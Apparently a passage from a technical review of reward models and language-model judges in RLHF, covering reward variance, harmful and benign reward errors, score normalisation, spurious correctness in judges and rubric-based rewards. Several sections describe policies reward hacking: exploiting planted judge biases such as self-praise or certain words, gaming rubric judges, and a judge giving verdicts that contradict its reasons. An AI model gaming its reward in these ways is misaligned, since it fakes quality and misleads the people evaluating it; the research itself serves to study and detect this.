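The reward can also rise slowly because the reward model scores the policy's answers too close together, even if it ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores the reward variance, and they show with proofs and experiments that accuracy doesn't measure it.

Two replies are enough to show the effect. Suppose the policy gives the nervous speaker the warm reply with probability $p=e^{a}/(e^{a}+e^{b})$ and otherwise the blunt one. Here $a$ and $b$ are the policy's internal scores for the two replies, called logits. If the reward model scores the warm reply higher by $\delta$, the gradient of the expected reward is

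$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}=p(1-p)\,\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}=-p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

When the two replies are equally likely, the gradient on each logit has size $\delta/4$, which is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. Both reward models have perfect accuracy on this pair, but the one with the smaller gap moves the policy a hundred times more slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and no KL penalty, raising the warm reply from 50% to 90% takes about 66 steps with a gap of 1 and about 6,640 with a gap of 0.01.

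Best-of-N sampling picks the warm reply in both cases. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### Reward variance and training time

For a prompt $x$ and policy $\pi$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

or half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy writes independently. In the two-reply example it is $\delta^2/4$. Answers count in proportion to their probability. A reward model may score a good reply ten points above a page of gibberish, but this adds almost nothing to the variance if the policy almost never writes gibberish. The large score gap that Chang and colleagues found on HelpSteer3 came from the dataset's labelled answers, so the scores of the policy's own answers may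 have been much closer together.

The main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward on any prompt to rise by a chosen amount $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{1/3}}.$$

The average is over the training prompts, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, with or without a KL penalty. Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when the variance is low, but a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

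The theorem assumes bounded rewards, infinitely small steps and exact gradients, which would require summing over every possible answer. The constant $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length $L$ and how strongly the policy's parameters affect its logits. Since $c$ contains a factor of $1/(8L^2)$, which is less than one two-millionth when $L$ is 512 tokens, the bound can't predict how long a real run will take. High variance also doesn't guarantee fast training.

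The cube-root bound understates the slowdown in the two-reply case. Shrinking the gap by a factor of 100 divides the variance by 10,000, which raises the bound about 22-fold, while the actual training time rises 100-fold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, Razin and colleagues prove a square-root bound, which matches the 100-fold slowdown.

With the same simplified policy, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one trains it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest and ranks all the other answers in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, only 0.2% of all pairs contain the good answer, so the model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Training still moves the policy towards the good answer, provided the policy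 already writes it often enough. This example is extreme, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models aren't inherently slow. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

### Six reward models and one starting policy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The models differed in how many prompts came with pairs of answers sampled from the starting policy (on-policy pairs) instead of the dataset's own answers. The researchers used the gold reward to label all the pairs.

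The sixth reward model was a copy of the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. This shrinks the gaps between scores but preserves the ranking, so the model is perfectly accurate. The researchers then trained a policy on each reward model with RLOO, which uses less compute than PPO, and repeated each run three times.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
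|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed copy of the gold reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers rescaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts, so that the variances could be compared. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance is between answers to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts.

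The compressed copy raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

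Razin and colleagues then correlated each property of the six reward models with the rise in gold reward after one epoch, which covered half the training prompts. They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
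|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Variance alone predicted the gold reward well only in the first experiment. With six reward models, even the correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.98. Variance predicted the rise in the proxy reward better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy moves, while accuracy affects whether that movement improves the gold reward. The combined measure did well in four of the five experiments. In the exception, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, between 0.685 and 0.755.

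Variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 among the five trained models, so the main experiment can't separate them using those models alone. The compressed copy supplies nearly all the evidence that the two properties differ, and it also makes the correlation with on-policy accuracy negative. The copy is artificial and uneven. Almost all its variance comes from the half of the prompts that the researchers left unchanged, where the variance averages about 0.22, close to the gold reward's 0.256. On the other half, the policy gets almost no guidance. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of prompts compressed or the factor of 0.001 made little difference to the pattern, but real reward models with perfect rankings and compressed scores may be rare.

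### Different policies, different reward models

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose one reward model gives 1 to a numbered practice plan for the nervous speaker, another gives 1 to a comforting message, and each gives −1 to everything else. Both replies are good. If a policy writes the plan 20% of the time and the message once in a million attempts, its reward variance is 0.64 under the first model and 0.000004 under the second. The second model would be far better for a policy with these frequencies reversed. Razin and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea and conclude that no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

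They also tested it with four public reward models and six policies. The table gives the rise in gold reward after training with RLOO. From left to right, the reward models scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on the original *RewardBench*.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
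| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model differs between policies, though less than the theorem allows. The model with the highest benchmark score was best for four of the six policies, and some of the gaps between models are within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised its own reward the most, but it was the least accurate on the policies' answers and never gave the best gold reward.

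For all four Llama policies, the best reward model was also built on Llama, which fits the lineage rule of Malik and colleagues. With only four reward models, this could be a coincidence. When the researchers repeated the 1-billion-parameter runs with GRPO, a Gemma-based model did best with the fine-tuned Llama policy, but its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. None of these runs used PPO.

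### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance at the start of training can also mislead. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (April 2026) studied which answers gain probability during training and sorted a reward model's errors by their effect on the gold reward. In the simplest version of their analysis, an answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The logit of a common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore rise faster than that of a rare answer that is much better.

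In their example, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and three bad ones −1. The policy initially gives the best answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50%. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start of training, first with these rewards and then with the mediocre answer's reward wrongly set to −1.

| Answer | Initial probability | Change with true rewards | Change with the error |
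|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and stalls there. With the wrong reward, the policy moves directly to the best answer, so the error is beneficial.

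We would expect the opposite from the starting reward variance, which is 0.82 with the true rewards and only 0.19 with the error. The variance collapses later, once the policy is stuck. A policy that gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time has a reward variance of about 0.0004.

Some reward model errors are *benign*, meaning they have little effect on training. If a reward model wrongly scores an answer below the policy's current average, training generally makes that answer less likely, which does no harm unless the answer was one of the best. A wrong score also has little effect if the policy almost never writes that answer.

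*Harmful* errors include the familiar one of giving a bad answer the highest score. They also include giving a bad answer a middling score, because the policy can stall on it as it does on the mediocre answer in the example.

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay learning of the best answer for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their analysis covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy. The main theorem also assumes that the answers are unrelated, so that making one more likely doesn't directly promote another. Real answers often share features. When the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help the policy reach the best answer, and penalising it could keep the policy from ever getting there.

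A similar trap appeared when researchers used GRPO to train a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to start its response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When each rule earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one. When it earned a point only for following both rules, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Removing partial credit avoided the trap, but the policy then depended on finding a fully correct answer by chance.

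### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used these categories to modify the accuracy measure. Besides the comparisons that ordinary accuracy counts as right, harm-aware accuracy accepts those in which every rejected answer scores below the average for the policy's own answers to the prompt. If $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-_k$ are the rejected ones and $\bar V(x)$ is that average, estimated from ten samples, the condition is

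$$\max_k r(x,y^-_k)\;<\;\max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\}.$$

Suppose the policy's answers earn an average reward of 0.6, and a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this wrong ranking as an error, because training would make both answers less likely. It would count the error if the rejected answer scored 0.9, because training would make that answer more likely. The measure can miss a harmful error when the chosen answer is excellent, since training would make the policy less likely to give an answer it should learn.

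To test the measure, the researchers trained four policies with RLOO on each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward, with three runs for each combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

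Harm-aware accuracy also did better at picking a single reward model. For the two Llama policies, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy gave the best result, while the one with the highest ordinary accuracy missed 26% and 18% of the possible gain. For the OLMo policy, the harm-aware choice was worse, missing 22% of the possible gain compared with 16% for the ordinary choice. In each case the choice was between the same two reward models, whose harm-aware scores differed by only one to four comparisons out of 500. For the Qwen policy, both measures picked the same reward model, and they differed for only three reward models, by at most 0.4 percentage points.

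Results for five of the reward models show how much the policy matters.

| Reward model | *RewardBench 2* | Accuracy | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 0.796 | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 2.179 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64.8 | 0.864 | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | no score | 0.850 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
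| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 39.0 | 0.828 | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 0.778 | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

The last four columns give the rise in gold reward. The InternLM2 reward model was the best of all 13 for the OLMo policy, but two other policies collapsed when trained with it. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained 1-billion-parameter Llama policy to its starting point in under 1% of comparisons, so the collapse doesn't depend on the choice of gold reward. The reward model's accuracy of 0.828, sixth among the 13, didn't predict the collapse. On a second dataset, the change in gold reward for the same pairing averaged −0.69 across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.92, so the damage varied greatly from run to run.

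Smaller differences depend on the gold reward. RM-Gemma-2B gave the third-best result for this Llama policy with ArmoRM as the gold reward, but the second-worst with the Skywork model from the first row.

### Rescaling the rewards

If scores are too close together, the obvious remedy is to multiply them by a constant. In the two-reply example, multiplying by 100 widens the gap from 0.01 to 1 and solves the problem. With a KL penalty, this changes the best policy in the same way as dividing the KL coefficient by 100.

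In real training, the gradient is estimated from a few sampled answers, so multiplying the scores by a constant magnifies the sampling noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments. Their optimiser, Adam, may partly explain this, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. Rescaling also can't correct a reward model that compresses scores on only some prompts.

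The measured variance also depends on how researchers put reward models on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the rewards for each prompt. If two reward models have the same gaps between answers but this constant varies more across prompts in one of them, dividing each model's rewards by their overall standard deviation shrinks that model's gaps more, so its variance looks lower.

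One of the experiments with Pythia-1B avoided this by dividing each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance. Every model then has an average variance of 1, so the theorem's variance term no longer distinguishes them. Yet the original variance still correlated at 0.94 with the rise in proxy reward and at 0.28 with the rise in gold reward. Razin and colleagues take this as evidence that the relationship holds after a change of scale. But something else must then explain the remaining differences, perhaps on-policy accuracy or how unevenly the variance is spread over prompts.

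GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this with dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts, which does not adjust for differences in spread between prompts. If a group has two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Without noise, this would remove the narrow-gap problem. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to compare public reward models, but they did not use it to train on the compressed copy, which would have tested this directly.

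However, reward models are noisy. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true gap between two answers to a prompt is 0.01, the reward model ranks them correctly only 56% of the time, whereas with a true gap of 1 it is almost always right. GRPO gives both prompts equally large advantages, so it amplifies what is mostly noise on the prompt with the smaller gap.

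*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Omitting the division improved both the quality and variety of the policy's answers with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, but had little effect where rewards were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related bound on the noise, and *MMR1* (2025) shows that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee a larger minimum improvement per update under GRPO. Normalisation therefore removes the dependence on scale, but it can't make up for a reward model that doesn't reliably distinguish between answers.

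Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between answers, or combining several models so that the answers to a prompt are less likely to get nearly equal scores from all of them. Sampling more answers per prompt would also make the gradient estimates less noisy. They leave open which works best.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

In the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, on-policy and off-policy accuracy ranked the five trained reward models in almost opposite orders. Models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that testing on answers from the policy's own starting model gave no consistent improvement.

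The difference may come from how the two groups made their reward models. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, which made some models better on the policy's answers and others better on the dataset's. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which probably lowers accuracy similarly on both kinds of answers, so a test on either kind would rank the models in much the same order. Public reward models differ in their training answers as well as their label quality, so the source of the test answers is more likely to matter for them.

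Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, relabelled with their gold reward, correlated negatively with the training results. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted the results better, even though the test answers came from UltraFeedback rather than the policy. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write brought no consistent improvement. These findings favour spending a limited labelling budget on the prompts that the training run will use, and adding answers from the policy if the candidate reward models learned from very different sources. Measuring reward variance requires no labels, only the reward model's scores for a few thousand of the policy's answers.

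## Language-model judges and rubrics as rewards

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasons before it scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers can tell it in words what to look for, let it use more computation on difficult comparisons, and read its reasons afterwards. With a conventional reward model, they can't tell from the score whether an answer was marked down for a mistake or only for being shorter.

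Reinforcement learning has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. To extend it to open-ended requests, developers write a rubric for each prompt and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an answer key as the simplest rubric, whose only criterion is that the answer matches the key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that rubrics can help even where a key exists, because the key doesn't check the reasoning behind a correct answer.

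Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula for the reward. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and the judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the description fits the answer and to 0 if not. The reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

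A rubric for the nervous speaker's request might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the panic | 3 | yes | no |
| Suggests practice that fits into one evening | 4 | yes | yes |
| Recommends rest | 2 | yes | yes |
| Dismisses the user's worry | −1 | no | yes |

The warm reply scores 10/10 and the blunt one 6/10. A developer can see where the gap comes from and change it by editing the rubric's weights, which is impossible with a conventional reward model.

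A language-model judge's benchmark accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it trains policies. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on the original *RewardBench* but trained better policies.

### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

*R-Align*, published in February 2026, compares Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, with RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically to judge answers. Their accuracies differed by less than a point on HelpSteer3, *RewardBench 2* and the human preference data of Frick and colleagues (PPE).

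The researchers used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO under the same settings. The judge compared every answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer, and −1 if the judge didn't or if the answer was much longer than the fixed one. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction following and chat kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge, and collapsed with RRM-32B.

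To explain the difference, the researchers looked at the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer comforts the user and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but only because a list is easier to scan. The researchers call this spurious correctness, meaning a right verdict with an unsound reason. The spurious correctness rate is the share of right verdicts that have this fault. The fidelity score is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right, so

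$$\text{fidelity}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{spurious correctness}).$$

| Test set | Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| *RewardBench 2* | Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
| *RewardBench 2* | RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| PPE | Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 36.9% | 41.1% |
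| PPE | RRM-32B | 65.1% | 62.4% | 24.5% |

Some of the spurious verdicts are lucky guesses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics, but a random choice between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the true reason for a share $k$ of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. Its accuracy is then $k+(1-k)/2$. If its accuracy is 74%, then $k$ is 0.48 and 35% of its right verdicts are lucky.

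Qwen3-14B's 40.0% on HelpSteer3 is not much higher than this, but RRM-32B's 59.0% is much higher. Either RRM-32B relied on features that often accompany the better answer, such as a clear layout, or it gave valid reasons missing from the researchers' reference. Relying on such features would harm training, because a policy can exploit them just as it can exploit a bias towards length.

### What seven judges can establish

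The researchers trained a policy with each of seven judges and correlated the judges' test scores with the policies' average results. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity. Because there were only seven judges, the 95% confidence interval of the correlation for accuracy on HelpSteer3 is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.9.

Much of the contrast also comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The published correlations imply that the policy trained with it averaged about 54.8, while the other six policies averaged between 57.6 and 61.7. Recalculating the correlations without RRM-32B changes them considerably.

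| Test set | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts the results better than accuracy does, but by a much smaller margin. The claim that accuracy is nearly useless for choosing a judge therefore depends on one training run that went badly.

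*R-Align* reports a more controlled comparison that better supports the importance of reasons. Both judges started from Qwen3-8B, but one was rewarded for every correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts with sound reasons. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on the three test sets, but the second judge had a spurious correctness rate of 34.6% on HelpSteer3, against 44.6% for the first. The policy trained with the second judge averaged 59.7, against 57.6 for the policy trained with the first. It scored 5.9 points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.1 points higher on a coding test, where a persuasive style could not affect the scores, but 3.4 points lower on one instruction-following test.

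Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3 it summarised comments from human annotators, but for the other two test sets it received only the correct label and had to explain it. When Gemini 3 Pro was also the judge, its spurious correctness rate on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, the lowest of all the models, as might be expected when the same model wrote the reference reasons and did the marking.

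People checked whether Qwen3-14B's reasons matched the reference for 53 correct verdicts, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This supports Gemini 3 Pro's ability to match reasons, but not the correctness of the reference. If an answer is better for two good reasons and the reference contains only one, a judge that gives only the other gets no credit. The researchers reply that there is usually one decisive reason, because strong models rarely failed the test. Strong models may also have passed because they explain preferences in similar ways.

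### Reasons from human annotators

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this circularity by taking the reference reasons from people. They split annotators' comments on HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points, usually about specific faults, and measured the share a judge found when it could list only five reasons. The best models found only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the points.

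One prompt was for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini picked the right answer. o3 found that the losing answer exceeded the limit and never named the game. o3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and for stating that it kept to the limit, without checking whether it did.

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. It went from finding 25% of the points humans raised to finding 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the judge found 37% of the points. A policy trained with this second judge won 69% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, against 62% for a policy trained with the first. But the second judge was also more accurate on two other benchmarks, by two and six percentage points,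 so the better reasons may not be the only cause of the better policy.

The same study includes evidence that a judge's stated reasons need not determine its verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to write good ones but then gave verdicts that contradicted them. A judge might also pick a winner first and then write reasons to fit. In that case, high fidelity would show that the judge can write the reasons a careful annotator would give, but not that it used them to decide.

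Having another language model grade the reasons would save on annotators. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this on 49 critiques that people had labelled as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 73% of them correctly when it assessed them directly and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 27% and 73%. Both models were much more accurate when they had a human critique for comparison, though the sample is small.

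### Errors in the judge and errors in the rubric

A rubric splits one large judgement into many small ones, and a policy can exploit mistakes in any of them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three models.

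With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

The policy trained with the strong judge had a different problem. The panel preferred its medical answers to the starting model's on 86% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's on 78% when comparing the answers without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. This is understandable, since a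 rubric writer can list what a good medical answer should contain but can't foresee every false statement a policy might add. A better judge would apply such a rubric more faithfully, but it wouldn't correct the imbalance.

The panel can make mistakes, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting. Still, both ways of using the panel rely on the same models, so their disagreement can't come from a difference in the models' ability.

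### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge may have many biases at once, so researchers can rarely tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted one known bias at a time. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. One judge scored each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave the clean reward. A second judge checked the answer for a planted feature and set $b$ to 1 if it was present and to 0 otherwise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on

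$$r_{\text{planted}}=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b.$$

The four planted features were certain words, a fixed format, a friendly closing and praise of the answer itself. The researchers tested each on an instruction-following task and on medical questions, in eight runs. In six, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the planted-bias reward kept climbing while the clean reward fell or levelled off. The exceptions were the friendly closing in instruction following and the fixed format in medical answers. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in time.

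They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures passed their thresholds. One was the average gap between the rewards, and the other was the share of top-scoring answers that had the planted feature. The average gap is half the share of all answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers have it. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

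| Task | Planted feature | Start of hacking (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
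| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Within each task, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. This may be because training on the rubric makes good answers more likely, along with any features they happen to contain. With only three features per task, it could also be a coincidence.

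A larger bonus also made hacking begin sooner for the planted words in medical answers, at step 70 with a bonus of 1 and step 133 with a bonus of 0.3. The fixed format spread slowly whatever the bonus, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced this format only 66% of the time, against at least 95% for the other features.

The researchers then tested the policies on a benchmark close to the training task (IFBench for instruction following, HealthBench for medical questions) and on two general benchmarks, Arena-Hard and WritingBench.

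| Task | Planted feature | IFBench or HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Medical questions | None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
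| Medical questions | Friendly closing | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Arena-Hard scores did not reveal the damage in four of the six cases. The policy that learned to praise its own instruction-following answers scored almost ten points lower than the clean run on IFBench but two points higher on Arena-Hard. WritingBench scores reflected the damage from instruction-following training but barely changed for two of the medical policies. A language model also judges Arena-Hard, and the researchers suspect that it favors some of the same features as the training judge.

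The same policy exploited one bias within 70 steps but took almost 500 to exploit another, so a short trial run can miss a serious flaw in the judge. These step counts don't predict when an ordinary judge's flaws would show up in training, because the bonus was large, at half the rubric's scale, and all the runs used one small policy.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using an experiment modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B was the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers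 then used the small judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, and the gold judge's assessment of the trained policies.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold reward by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell sharply |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell sharply |
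| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Fell sharply |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement with the gold judge was again a poor predictor of training results. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter one did, but policies trained with the smaller judge earned far higher gold rewards. Rubrics written by the gold judge improved the larger judge's agreement but did not prevent the collapse.

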